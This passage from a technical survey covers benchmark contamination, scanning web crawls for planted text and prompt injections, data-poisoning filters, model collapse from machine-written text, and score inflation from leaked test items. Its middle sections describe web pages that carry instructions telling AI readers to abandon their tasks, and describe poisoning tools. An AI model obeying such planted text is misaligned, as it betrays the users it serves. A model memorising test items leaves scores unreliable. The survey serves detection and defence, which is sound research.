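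The argument is strongest for lawsuits, where it matters whether the developer used that exact text. Someone judging a benchmark score also cares about copies and close paraphrases on other pages, since these can inflate the score too. But the OLMo 2 results show that finding comparable unseen text is just as serious a problem for benchmarks.

### Canary strings and random orderings

A canary string is a unique, meaningless sequence of characters that a benchmark's makers put in its files. Developers can search for it and exclude any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, it almost certainly trained on a document that included it.

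Canaries also provide a valid false-positive rate if the makers choose them at random. Suppose they draw one string from a list of *N* and publish only that one. After the model's release, they rank all *N* strings by how well the model predicts them. If the model never saw the published string, the chance that it ranks among the top *k* is at most

*k*/*N*.

With 1,000 strings, a model that has never seen the chosen string has at most a 1% chance of ranking it in the top ten. This holds even if the model assigns unusually high scores to certain strings, because the draw was independent of the model. The makers must fix the list and draw the string before release, and keep the rejected strings off the web. They also can't run many tests and report only the best result.

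A random question order works the same way. If the makers shuffle the questions before publication, the published order is effectively a canary drawn from all possible orders. This answers the objection of Zhang and colleagues, but few existing benchmarks come with a record of such a shuffle. The 14 excluded MMLU files show that an auditor can't assume one. Oren and colleagues therefore ask benchmark makers to shuffle their questions and say so.

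Makers of a new benchmark could write 2,000 questions, publish a random 1,000 and keep the rest private. The private half would provide the matched set that dataset inference needs and new questions of equal average difficulty for comparing accuracy. Public discussion of the published questions could still make them more familiar to a model that had never trained on the benchmark file.

These designs control false alarms but don't make leaks easier to detect. Someone who copies a question into a blog post will usually leave out the canary and the surrounding questions. Filters may also remove a meaningless string while keeping the questions next to it. A negative result is therefore much weaker evidence than a positive one.

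### What a single exposure leaves behind

In the experiment by Oren and colleagues, one copy of a test set averaged about 71,000 tokens, or roughly one in every 290,000 tokens of training data. That was too little for the order test to detect. In a training run of 22 trillion tokens, the same copy would make up about one token in 310 million. Larger models memorise more, which may partly offset the dilution, but none of these studies inserted a single copy into a run of that size. Later training can also weaken the traces these tests rely on.

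Dataset inference detected parts of the Pile in Pythia models, which saw most of their training text only once or twice. Text seen only once can therefore be detectable when there are a thousand or more such texts and a matched set of unseen texts for comparison. A few dozen leaked questions would leave a much weaker signal, and no test described here could reliably detect them.

A model can train on a single web copy more than once, however. The Olmo 3 training mix repeats its best web documents up to seven times, and a file repeated that often would exceed the four or so exposures that the order test needed in the smaller experiment.

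## Searching a crawl for planted text

Someone searching for planted text may not know what it says, whereas someone searching for leaked benchmark questions already has them. If an earlier attack or a published report has revealed the wording or the web address, a program can search the whole crawl for it. Otherwise they have to rely on indirect signs, such as the same odd string on many unrelated sites, most of which also have innocent explanations.

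### Scanning for known phrases

Some web pages contain instructions for any language model reading the page to abandon its task and do something else. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched for such instructions in about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts.

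The team searched for phrases because machine-learning detectors would have been too slow for so many pages. They collected phrases from research papers, industry reports and documented attacks, then swapped in synonyms to produce variants. The final list had 3,963 phrases.

Searching for one phrase at a time would have meant reading about 200 terabytes of data nearly 4,000 times. The Aho–Corasick algorithm finds every phrase in a single pass. It arranges the phrases in a tree, where phrases that begin with the same letters share a branch, and follows the tree as it reads the text. When the next letter doesn't fit the current phrase, the program jumps to another phrase whose beginning matches the letters it has just read. Suppose it is looking for "party" and "artisan", and the text is "partisan". After "part", the letter "i" rules out "party", but "art" is the beginning of "artisan", so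 the program continues from there and finds "artisan" without rereading any text.

The table shows what the scan found. The last column is per million pages scanned, or per million hosts in the bottom row.

| | Candidates | Confirmed | Share confirmed | Confirmed per million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Matches | 27,860 | 12,075 | 43% | 10 |
| Pages | 20,350 | 9,676 | 48% | 8 |
| Hosts | 999 | 285 | 29% | 11 |

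Common false matches included tutorials, documentation and code examples. To separate these from real instructions, the researchers grouped matches that had the same phrase, surrounding text and position on the page. They inspected a random sample of 1,000 groups to learn which kinds of harmless text recurred, gave similar matches the same label, and checked the unresolved ones individually. A match counted as real if the text was functioning as an instruction to a model, rather than quoting or describing such an instruction.

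The researchers accepted matches in HTTP headers, the lines of technical information a server sends before a page, without review. They assumed that any listed phrase in a header was a deliberate instruction. That is plausible, but headers supplied 5,408 of the 12,075 confirmed matches, and the team confirmed only about 30% of the candidates found elsewhere.

The confirmed pages are also concentrated on a few sites, averaging 34 per host, so a handful of sites could considerably change the rate of 8 pages per million from one snapshot to the next.

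### What the rate of 8 per million means

Most of the instructions target programs that read a page and act on it immediately, such as scrapers, search assistants and systems that screen job applications, so this rate does not estimate how much text people have planted to influence training. The researchers also searched Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387 instructions. More than half of these are meant to make a program produce garbage, and about a quarter are meant to stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material.

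Most of the instructions would not reach a training corpus. About 70% of the 15,387 instructions were in headers, comments, metadata or structured data, which text extraction normally discards. The rest were in ordinary page elements, on 3,276 pages across all three sources. Even if all those pages came from Common Crawl and remained after extraction and filtering, the rate in the extracted text would be below 3 per million.

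However, the result is a lower bound on the number of instructions on the web. The scan finds only wording close to the phrases on its list, so it misses unfamiliar or disguised instructions, most instructions in other languages, and any in images. Common Crawl also doesn't collect pages behind a login, and it may miss instructions that some sites show only to AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues do not say how many cases they missed.

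Many of the instructions had been online for a long time. The Internet Archive had saved some of the affected pages a year earlier, and 66% of those pages already contained an instruction then.

In *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Brunner, Liu and Pande of Google describe a similar scan of several Common Crawl snapshots. They searched for well-known phrases, had Gemini judge whether each match was out of place in its document, and reviewed the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, often teaching material about prompt injection. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Without the underlying counts, it is hard to say how much of that increase was due to chance.

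### Searching by address

Searching a crawl by web address can find planted text whose wording keeps changing, if the addresses that serve it are known. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, traced the output of tools that website owners use against AI crawlers. One, Poison Fountain, generates text and code with deliberate errors. Others are tarpits, which trap a crawler in an endless series of generated pages. The researchers used Reddit discussions to find eight public addresses that served such material, then checked what Common Crawl had stored from them between January and June 2026.

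The archive contained tool output from three of the eight addresses, with 704 captures of 564 distinct documents. Only 14 of those documents came from Poison Fountain. The other 550 came from tarpits, whose main purpose is to waste a crawler's time. Common Crawl reports 2.16 billion pages in its October 2026 snapshot. If the six earlier snapshots were about as large, the 704 captures amount to one page in 18 million.

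The list of eight addresses missed most of the material. The developer of another tarpit runs two sites that no Reddit post in the study had mentioned. Common Crawl had stored 4,353 distinct documents from them, nearly eight times as many as the researchers found through Reddit.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for one tarpit's pages in FineWeb, a public training corpus built from Common Crawl. They scanned the parts of FineWeb that came from two 2025 snapshots, more than 443 million documents, and found one page. Its timestamp matched that of the archived capture to the second. A random sample would have needed to include 95% of those documents to have a 95% chance of containing that page.

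### Counting a propaganda network

Counts of articles from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin news sites, depend heavily on which domains and languages they include. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found that Common Crawl held only 37 of the network's articles in November 2024. A year later, the crawl held about 40,000 articles from the network's English-language site.

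In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi got a much larger number by matching 306 domains against 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents from 2013 to 2024. Nearly two million documents from 2024 matched, although the analysis left out English documents. *Extending the BEND Framework to Webgraphs* (2025) describes the same network as having 193 domains.

Brandizzi's list probably produces too many matches. Only 2.68% of the matching documents were classed as hardcore propaganda when compared with typical propaganda phrases. Two-thirds of the matches were in Ukrainian or Slovak, and Ukraine and Slovakia both have established newspapers with "Pravda" in their names, so the list may have included some of these.

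Brandizzi also searched Nemotron, a filtered training dataset from NVIDIA. The domains supplied 2 documents per million in its low-quality part and 30 per million in its high-quality part. If 2.68% of those 30 were hardcore propaganda, the rate would be about 0.8 per million. The filters seem to have favoured these sites, perhaps because news articles are usually well written.

Searching by domain can also produce an undercount, because other sites quote and link to the articles. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found links on 919 sites between July 2024 and July 2025, and just over 80% of the citations it reviewed treated the articles as credible. A domain search would miss all of these pages, although many of their writers presumably did not intend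 to influence a model.

The source of a page doesn't show whether someone planted its text deliberately, either. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media supplied between 0.2% and 0.5% of the English FineWeb pages from snapshots between 2013 and 2020 (2,000 to 5,000 pages per million). Most of these pages were ordinary journalism or propaganda for human readers.

A page's presence in a crawl also doesn't prove that a model trained on it. DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentences of known articles. The model completed an article by the Russian broadcaster RT almost word for word, and Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. It couldn't reproduce articles from another Russian operation, although the crawl held nearly 10,000 of the operation's pages. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, or the model may have seen each one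 too few times to memorise it.

### Signs of an unknown campaign

One sign of planting is an unusual string that appears on many hosts with no obvious connection. A program can look for such strings by counting how many different hosts contain each long n-gram, then excluding n-grams that were already common in older snapshots. It should count before deduplication, which removes the copies.

Most of the strings that a search for repeated text finds will be harmless, such as cookie notices, software licences and popular quotations. The search also misses text that differs on every page. In 2,000 documents that Zhang and colleagues collected from Poison Fountain, each confirmed error appeared only once, and the material that recurred was ordinary text and code that the tool had reused. In the prompt injections that Khodayari and colleagues studied, 54 templates covered 95% of the cases, so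 a search for repeated strings could have found most of them. Another 144 templates appeared only once each.

A sudden increase in one kind of text is easier to see. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, gave a language model tools for querying the Slovak part of the training corpus FineWeb2, which has 26.5 million documents. The model's queries revealed a machine-generated content farm, spread over 2,851 hosts, that the corpus's filters had not removed. The farm was almost absent before 2022 but made up 38.7% of the documents from one 2023 snapshot and 5.3% of the whole collection.

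That farm was large enough to find without looking at growth. When Šuppa and colleagues gave the same model 300 random documents, about 16 of which would have come from the farm, the model also identified the problem. A campaign with one page on each of 250 hosts would hardly change any host's page count. Tracking a particular claim instead of a domain could reveal such a campaign, but claims in the news also spread quickly.

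A site can also appear to grow because of how the crawler selects pages. Common Crawl explains that its crawler doesn't fetch a page again while the stored copy counts as fresh, so the number of pages from a site can change between snapshots even if the site doesn't. DFRLab suggests that the increase in Pravda pages came partly from the crawler giving the domain a higher priority.

### Checking for changed content

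Some datasets are published as lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the content separately. If the content at an address changes, later users receive something the dataset's makers never saw. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) recommends publishing a cryptographic hash with each address. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. The download program recalculates the hash and rejects any file that doesn't match.

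This defence works only if people use it. The researchers examined the six most popular download scripts for each of two image datasets, and only one script per dataset could verify hashes.

Hash checks suit images and other files that rarely change. A web page may change daily because of its advertisements or a list of recent articles, and its hash changes too. Differences that a reader can't see also change the hash. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), a study of descriptions of software tools, 34 of 781 comparisons wrongly indicated a change because one program had removed extra spaces before calculating the hashes and the other had not. For ordinary pages, comparing the extracted text of two captures and inspecting the large changes is more useful.

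A matching hash shows only that the content is the same as when someone recorded the hash. If the planted text was already there, the check will pass.

### Statistical outliers

Outlier filters look for documents that differ from the rest of a collection. Perplexity filters, for example, flag text that a language model assigns low probability to. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a perplexity filter set to flag at most 5% of clean examples. The filter caught 2.8% of the planted examples in one dataset and none in two others, because the planted text was more predictable than the clean text. In *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026), a perplexity filter caught 20 of 40 planted documents in a collection used for search but also removed about 512,000 clean ones, or 25.6%.

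Another kind of filter estimates how strongly each example influences the trained model. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) tested one, combined with a check of the model's behaviour, on training data for summarisation models. When 10% of the examples were planted, the combination found over 86% of them, and over 88% of its flags were correct. These figures imply a false-positive rate of about 1.3%.

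The table applies these error rates to the invented corpus, which has 250 planted documents in a billion. This assumes the rates would stay the same, although none of the tests used pretraining data.

| Test | Planted documents found | Clean documents flagged | Clean documents flagged per planted one found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, best dataset | 7 | 50 million | 7 million |
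| *Poisoning the Neighborhood* | 125 | 256 million | 2 million |
| *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* | 215 | 13 million | 60,000 |

The influence filter did well in its own test because one in ten examples was planted. In the invented corpus, fewer than 2 in 100,000 of its flags would be correct. It would also take a lot of computation, since influence methods need a separate calculation for each document, based on how that document would change the model. *GradSentry* (2026) introduces another filter that needs one, and its tests cover only fine-tuning, the later training on smaller datasets.

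Other tests also give little reason for optimism. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), three anomaly detectors and a language model judge searched for 100 planted examples among 5,040 clean ones, and most configurations found none. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for images with captions, removed 5% to 10% of each clean single-source collection and 20% of a clean collection that combined several sources. A web crawl is far more varied than any of these datasets.

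What counts as unusual also depends on the collection. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) notes that vocabulary about computer attacks is rare in general text but common in technical writing. A filter based on rare words could therefore flag ordinary security articles and miss planted text among them.

Checking whether a document is correct avoids this problem but is hard to automate. Zhang and colleagues asked six language models to find errors in Poison Fountain's output. The best reached a kappa of 0.57 with human labels, compared with 0.92 among the human reviewers. The researchers also tried to detect invented names in code by looking them up in a table of real ones. The lookup wrongly flagged 61.5% of genuine names because the table didn't contain them.

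High detection rates on planted documents can also be misleading. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) notes that in some test sets, the planted documents all repeat a target question word for word, or are much longer or shorter than the clean ones. A filter could score almost perfectly by detecting only the repeated question or the difference in length. Planted documents should therefore match the clean ones in length and format.

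### Estimating what two searches missed

Capture–recapture, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations, can estimate how many planted documents two searches both missed. Suppose the first search finds *n*₁ confirmed documents, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* documents appear in both results. The estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂/*m*.

If the first search finds 120 planted documents, the second finds 90, and 60 appear in both, the estimated total is 120 × 90/60 = 180. The second search found half of the first search's documents, so it presumably found half of all the planted documents. Together, the searches found 150 different documents, so about 30 were not found. With these counts, the 95% margin of error for the total is about 18.

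The formula assumes that finding a document with one search makes it no more or less likely that the other will find it. Two searches of the same crawl usually violate this assumption, because some documents are easier to find than others. Suppose that 150 of 250 planted documents use familiar wording, and each search finds 80% of those but only 10% of the other 100. Each search then finds 130 documents, and about 97 are found by both. The estimate is 130 × 130/97, or about 174, which implies that the searches missed 11 documents, when they missed 87.

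Both searches mostly turn up the same easy-to-find documents, so their overlap, *m*, is too large and the estimate is too low. The scans by Google and by Khodayari and colleagues would have this problem, since both relied on known phrases. Pairing a phrase search with a list of addresses from outside reports would work better. The estimate still excludes documents that neither search could find.

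Searches that cover different parts of the web can instead make the estimate too high. Khodayari and colleagues found 285 hosts in Common Crawl, at most 98 of which also appeared in their results from Censys or Shodan. The formula would give a total of at least 5,400 hosts. But Common Crawl mainly follows links, while Censys and Shodan scan the internet for servers, so the overlap may be small because they cover different sites. The true total could then be lower.

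False matches can also raise the estimate, since they add to *n*₁ or *n*₂ but rarely to *m*. Researchers should therefore confirm the matches before applying the formula.

### Looking for 250 documents in a billion

A scan for known phrases is practical even at this rate. Khodayari and colleagues had 10,674 false candidates among 1.2 billion pages, about 9 per million. A list with the same false-positive rate would flag about 8,900 clean documents in the invented corpus, plus any of the 250 planted ones that contain a listed phrase. At a minute per document, reading them all would take about 150 hours.

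A search doesn't have to find all 250 planted documents, because one confirmed document provides wording, links and a host to search for next. If a check had a 1% chance of catching each document, and its misses were independent, it would catch at least one of the 250 about 92% of the time. But documents from the same campaign probably resemble one another, so a check that misses one may miss them all.

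For this reason, finding nothing doesn't certify that a corpus is clean. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone has planted text in a corpus, and a search would expose half of all such campaigns. If it finds nothing, the chance falls only to

0.05/(0.05 + 0.90) = 5.3%.

The assumption that the search would expose half of all campaigns is also hard to check. Seeded documents test only whether the search finds the kinds of planted text its designers thought of. Reading random documents requires no list of patterns, but ruling out a rate of one in four million would mean reading 12 million documents, and readers might not recognise planted text.

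If a search finds nothing, the developer can truthfully report that the scan found none of the listed phrases or addresses in a particular version of the corpus, and state what share of seeded copies the same scan found. A developer who keeps each document's address and capture time can search again when someone discovers a new campaign.

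## How machine-written text affects models trained on it

About 24% of crawled pages with usable text now contain some machine-written text. Whether developers should remove it depends on how it affects models, and the evidence conflicts. In theory, even a small share can limit how much a model gains from more data, but in large experiments some synthetic text (text generated by a model) has sped up training.

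### Model collapse

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in 2023 for what happens when each model in a series trains on the output of the previous one. In early collapse, the models lose the rare content of the original data. In late collapse, they blur different kinds of content together, and their output no longer resembles the original data.

Rare content disappears because each generation of models is trained on only a sample of what the previous one could produce. If an unusual surname appears on average once per sample, it has about a 37% chance of being missing from the next sample, and a model trained on that sample can't pass the name on. Common names last much longer. In a simple version of this process, the number of generations before only one name remains is proportional to the sample size. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*,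 conclude that total collapse is no practical threat with trillions of tokens, although rare content can vanish much sooner.

Errors can also build up in common content. Suppose a "model" is the mean and variance of *n* numbers, and each generation draws *n* new numbers from the previous model. Each new mean differs from the last by a random error with variance σ²/*n*, where σ² is the variance of the original numbers. After *t* generations, the mean's expected squared error is *t*σ²/*n*, which grows without limit.

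The result changes if each generation's numbers join the earlier ones instead of replacing them. Generation *t* then supplies only 1/*t* of the data, and its random error moves the mean only 1/*t* as far. If the fitted variance stays close to σ², the expected squared error is about

(σ²/*n*)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*t*²),

which never exceeds 1.65σ²/*n*.

Schaeffer and colleagues point out that many of the alarming results assume new synthetic data replaces the earlier data, although in practice the existing web remains after a model is trained. Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, studied a case in between, where all the data accumulates but each model trains on a fixed amount of it. Performance declined slowly over the generations. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) finds that, in its statistical model, collapse is inevitable when training uses only synthetic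 data. Adding real data can keep later models close to the original, but only if the amount of synthetic data is limited.

### Three meanings of collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers and sorted them into three families.

The first group of definitions of model collapse uses the model's error on real data. Some researchers call any increase in this error a collapse, while others require it to grow without limit. Two teams therefore disagreed about whether the same image generator had collapsed. Its error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off.

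The second concerns changes in what a model produces, such as less variety, missing rare content or material unlike anything in the original data. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model, on Wikipedia text and then repeatedly on its own output. Its perplexity on real text rose, then fell, and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Later generations also produced text that the first would never have produced. Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition used.

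The third effect is a change in the scaling law, the relationship between the amount of training data and a model's error. More data either helps less than it would if all of it were real, or stops helping at some point.

These kinds of damage don't always occur together. Suppose rare subjects make up 0.1% of a test and a model's error on them doubles, while its error on everything else falls by 1%. If the errors started out equal, the average error falls by 0.9%, so a developer who watched only the average would see an improvement.

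Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic rise in error for models trained on a growing mixture of real and synthetic data. They do expect some rare content to disappear, though they can't say how much, and they think scaling laws may change.

### How a small share could stop more data from helping

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, prove that a constant share of synthetic data, however small, can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. The proof covers regression, where a model learns to predict a number from several inputs. It assumes that the real and synthetic examples have similar inputs but different rules linking those inputs to the number, and that the model's task is to predict the real ones.

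Linear regression with unlimited data shows where the extra error comes from. Let **w** be the weights that relate inputs to outputs in the real data, and **w** + **δ** the weights in the synthetic data. If a share *q* of the training data is synthetic, the best fit to the mixture is the weighted average, **w** + *q***δ**. Its extra squared error on real data is

*q*²*g*, where *g* = **δ**ᵀ**Σδ**.

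Here **Σ** is the covariance matrix of the inputs, and *g* is the extra error that a model trained only on synthetic data would have. The number of examples doesn't appear in the formula, so adding more data with the same mixture can't reduce this error.

A limited dataset also adds sampling error, which is roughly σ²*d*/*n* for *n* examples, *d* weights and noise variance σ². The table shows how many examples it takes for the sampling error to fall to the level of the extra error, assuming *g* equals σ².

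| Synthetic share | Extra error | Examples per weight at which the two errors are equal |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 0.000001*g* | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 0.0001*g* | 10,000 |
| 10% | 0.01*g* | 100 |
| 24% | 0.058*g* | 17 |

A share of 0.1% changes the scaling law, but in this example nobody would notice until the dataset had about a million examples per weight. Language models are far more complicated than linear regression, so the table can't provide thresholds for them. The table does show that more data can eventually stop helping even when the loss is negligible.

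Dohmatob and colleagues find that the harm from machine-written training text can increase with model size until a model has enough parameters to fit all its training examples exactly. Beyond that point, the harm may shrink as models get larger, but it doesn't disappear.

The team tested these predictions on small networks trained on images of handwritten digits and on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, trained on simple stories. The preprint of *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) gives 1% as an example of a harmful share of synthetic data, while the published version gives 0.1%. *Context Collapse* (2026), a survey of this research, repeats the 0.1% figure. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) cites 1% when describing the GPT-2 experiment. It is safer to treat 0.1% as an illustration of the theorem than as a measured threshold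 for language models.

### Mixtures that train faster

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens of text. The human-written text was unfiltered English from Common Crawl. They used Mistral-7B, an open model, to produce three kinds of synthetic text: web pages rewritten in clear prose, web pages rewritten as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters based on topics from the crawl. They measured how well each trained model predicted text from 14 parts of the Pile and from Wikipedia.

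With larger amounts of training data, models trained on one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds web text reached the same loss (prediction error) 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten pages alone was no better than training on web text.

Models trained only on machine-written textbook chapters had notably higher loss than models trained only on web text. Models trained on two-thirds textbook chapters also did worse than the web-only models, while those trained on one-third did worse at first but overtook them after about 20 billion tokens.

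The researchers also tried shares of machine-written text from 0.5% to 50% to find the best one. For pages rewritten in clear prose, the best share was consistently about 30%. For questions and answers, it fell from about 50% in small training runs to 30% in larger ones. For textbook chapters, it was often below 5% in small runs and rose in larger ones.

The team estimated the long-run effect by fitting a curve in which loss falls towards a fixed minimum as data increases. Every mixture containing synthetic text had a lower estimated minimum than web text alone, the opposite of what the regression result might suggest. But these minimums are extrapolated far beyond the models the team trained. The same fit gives pure textbook text a lower minimum than web text, although models trained on pure textbook text did notably worse in the actual runs.

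Synthetic text also had a slightly narrower vocabulary than the crawl, even where it reduced the loss. This is a mild sign of the second kind of collapse without the first.

### Why the results can both hold

Shumailov's experiments and Kang's differ most obviously in the number of rounds. Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models on one another's output, so errors could accumulate. Kang and colleagues generated text once, with a model that hadn't trained on it, and the successful mixtures kept at least a third of the human text.

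That doesn't explain the conflict with Dohmatob and colleagues, whose theorem also applies to a single round and to mixtures. The quality of the synthetic text explains it better. In the formula, *g* measures how far the synthetic data departs from the real data. A rewritten page keeps most of the content of its human-written original, so its *g* may be small. A textbook chapter generated from a topic has no such original to keep it accurate or varied.

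The theorem also treats the real training data as a perfect match for the test. Unfiltered web text isn't one, because it contains menus, advertisements and badly written pages that are rare in the test text. Suppose training only on web text causes an extra error of *a*, and the errors from web and synthetic text are unrelated. The extra error of a mixture is then

(1 − *q*)²*a* + *q*²*g*.

If *g* is twice *a*, this is lowest at *q* = 1/3, where it is a third less than for web text alone. Adding synthetic text can therefore help even when it is worse than the web text, because the two have different faults. If the web text matched the test perfectly, *a* would be zero and adding any synthetic text would do harm.

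Kang's results may therefore overstate the benefit for developers who already filter their web text carefully. Other experiments have also found harm in a single round of training. *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (2024) reports that models pretrained on larger shares of synthetic text performed worse, and certain n-grams were too common in that text.

### Text made for training and text found on the web

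Developers now make trillions of tokens of synthetic text. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic. In *Eating the Rainbow*, DatologyAI, which sells data curation, reports combining more than 10 trillion synthetic tokens with 10 trillion web tokens for the Trinity family of models.

Some models do well without any web text. *It's All Training* (2026) compares a 600-million-parameter model trained on a fully synthetic corpus with two otherwise identical models, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on educational PDFs. Even after the other two had extra training to follow instructions, the synthetic-text model led by 16 to 17 percentage points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 points on open-ended ones.

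This evidence doesn't show that machine-written pages in a crawl are good for a model. Developers who make synthetic training data choose the generator, the source material and the format, and they can discard text that doesn't help. The synthetic corpus in *It's All Training* includes practice in following instructions. People who publish machine-written pages usually want to attract visitors, sell something or save time, and nobody selects those pages for their value as training data.

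Crawled pages are also more varied than the synthetic text in these experiments. A researcher's article with machine-corrected grammar probably resembles Kang's rewritten pages, while a thousand product reviews generated from one prompt may be worse for a model than the textbook chapters. Both count equally towards the 24%, so the percentage alone is a poor guide to the likely effect on a model.

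### Experiments on crawled text

A direct test would be to train models on the same crawl with and without the pages a detector flags. No 2026 experiment of this kind appears to have published results.

Barbaro, Dyka and Palumbo used a detector from the company UncovAI to make three versions of FineWeb: one with the detected synthetic text, one without it, and one without part of the human text. The model trained only on human text did better than the one trained with synthetic text, even though it had less training text. The third version helps separate the effect of synthetic text from that of a smaller dataset.

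This is evidence of harm, but many of the flagged pages may have been human-written, because much of FineWeb dates from before language models were widely used. If the detector tends to flag repetitive or badly written pages, removing them could improve a model even if people wrote them.

For *FineWeb*, a 2024 report on the web corpus of the same name, a Hugging Face team trained two models with 1.8 billion parameters on each of 96 crawls, using 27 billion tokens per model. Words and phrases typical of ChatGPT became much more frequent in crawls after early 2023, but models trained on the newest crawls did well. The team concluded that synthetic text didn't seem to do drastic harm, at least in small training runs. However, crawls differ in many other ways, and the machine-written share of them was still much lower than it is now.

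*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) mixed text from small language models into human text, fine-tuned models on the result, and found no loss of accuracy from the contamination. It also found signs that removing more text than was contaminated could do harm. The tests were small and didn't include pretraining, so they can't rule out harm from a large share of machine-written text in a full training run.

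### When the count should change a decision

The relevant share is *q*, the share in the final training data rather than in the crawl.

When *q* is about 1% or less and the machine-written text is spread widely, removing it is hard to justify, because the theoretical penalty is tiny and detectors make too many mistakes at that level. At the error rates given earlier, removing every English page that the open Pangram model flags would discard about six human-written pages for each machine-written one.

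If 24% of pages were machine-written, the same detector would remove about five machine-written pages for each human-written one, and about 8% of the remaining pages would be machine-written. Removal is practical at this level, but the experiments don't show whether it helps. How much losing human text matters also depends on the training run. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Hashimoto and colleagues, 2026) found that large models with plenty of compute and limited data did best with no quality filter, although it didn't study machine-written text in particular.

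A developer in this position should run a small version of the missing experiment. One model would train on all the text, a second on the text with flagged pages removed, and a third on the text with the same number of unflagged pages removed instead, chosen to be similar in length, subject and quality. All three should train on the same number of tokens, with several runs each. The tests should use human-written text and report results for rare subjects separately, because an average can hide the loss of rare content.

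When machine-written text makes up more than about 50% of the data, the case for reducing its share without waiting for such a test is stronger, unless the text is known to be good. Kang and colleagues found the best results at or below roughly that level for all three kinds of synthetic text, and a mix with two-thirds textbook text did worse than one with none. The web as a whole is below 50%, but parts of a corpus can come much closer, as one Slovak snapshot did because of a single content farm.

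The kind of machine-written text can matter more than its share of the training data. Large groups of pages made from one template or prompt are the best candidates for removal, since they add little information and may crowd out rarer material. There is the least reason to remove pages that a person wrote and a model lightly edited, so a detector that reports the degree of editing is more useful than one that gives a yes-or-no answer.

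Few of these decisions require a precise estimate. Whether the share is 22% or 24% makes no practical difference, so once the margin of error is a few percentage points, further labelling is more useful for finding out what kinds of pages the detector flags.

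## How leaked benchmark items affect scores

Finding a test question in a corpus doesn't show that it raised a model's score. To measure the effect, several research groups have trained models on text containing a known number of copies of test questions. The gains range from nothing to almost the full score, depending on how often each question appears, how large the model is, how much other text it trains on, and whether it has to write an answer or only choose one.

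### Copies of the MATH test set

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, added full copies of the MATH test set to models' training data. The test set has 5,000 competition problems, and for each one a model has to write out a solution that ends in a checkable answer. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on 20 tokens per parameter. They varied the number of copies from 0 to 3,162 in roughly threefold steps. They kept the total number of tokens the same for each model size, so the copies replaced ordinary web text.

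With up to about 10 replicas, accuracy stayed close to that of the uncontaminated models, which solved almost nothing. At around 100 replicas, it jumped to nearly the maximum. Larger models benefited more from the same number of replicas.

The gains vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Accuracy was then at most 0.04%, even for models trained on 316 replicas. The models had memorised the solutions without learning to solve the problems. However, models this small can hardly do competition mathematics, so the experiment was unlikely to find a real improvement. Spiesberger and colleagues found that larger models can gain from reworded items.

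The high scores from memorised solutions also depended on greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable token. When the model instead drew tokens at random according to their probabilities, accuracy fell by a factor of up to 40 in the most contaminated models, compared with about 2 in models with 10 replicas or fewer. Accuracy fell most on long solutions, because each extra token is another chance for an error.

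### Why loss falls before accuracy rises

A single replica had little effect on accuracy but clearly lowered the loss on the test set. Loss is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens of the reference solutions, so it falls whenever any of those tokens becomes easier to predict. Accuracy improves only if the model gets a whole solution right.

Suppose a model can't solve a problem and has to recite a 200-token solution from memory. If it picks the right token 90% of the time, its chance of reciting the whole solution is 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion. At 99% the chance is 13%, and at 99.9% it is 82%. Token prediction can therefore improve a lot before accuracy visibly changes, and accuracy then rises steeply. This calculation is too strict, since a model can sometimes recover from a wrong token, but it explains the jump.

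It takes less contamination to raise scores on multiple-choice tests, because the model only has to rate the right option above the others. A slight change in probability can be enough.

### Is one replica worth more than unlimited clean text?

Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a scaling law to the test loss for each number of replicas:

*L* = *E* + *C*₀*C*^(−*α*).

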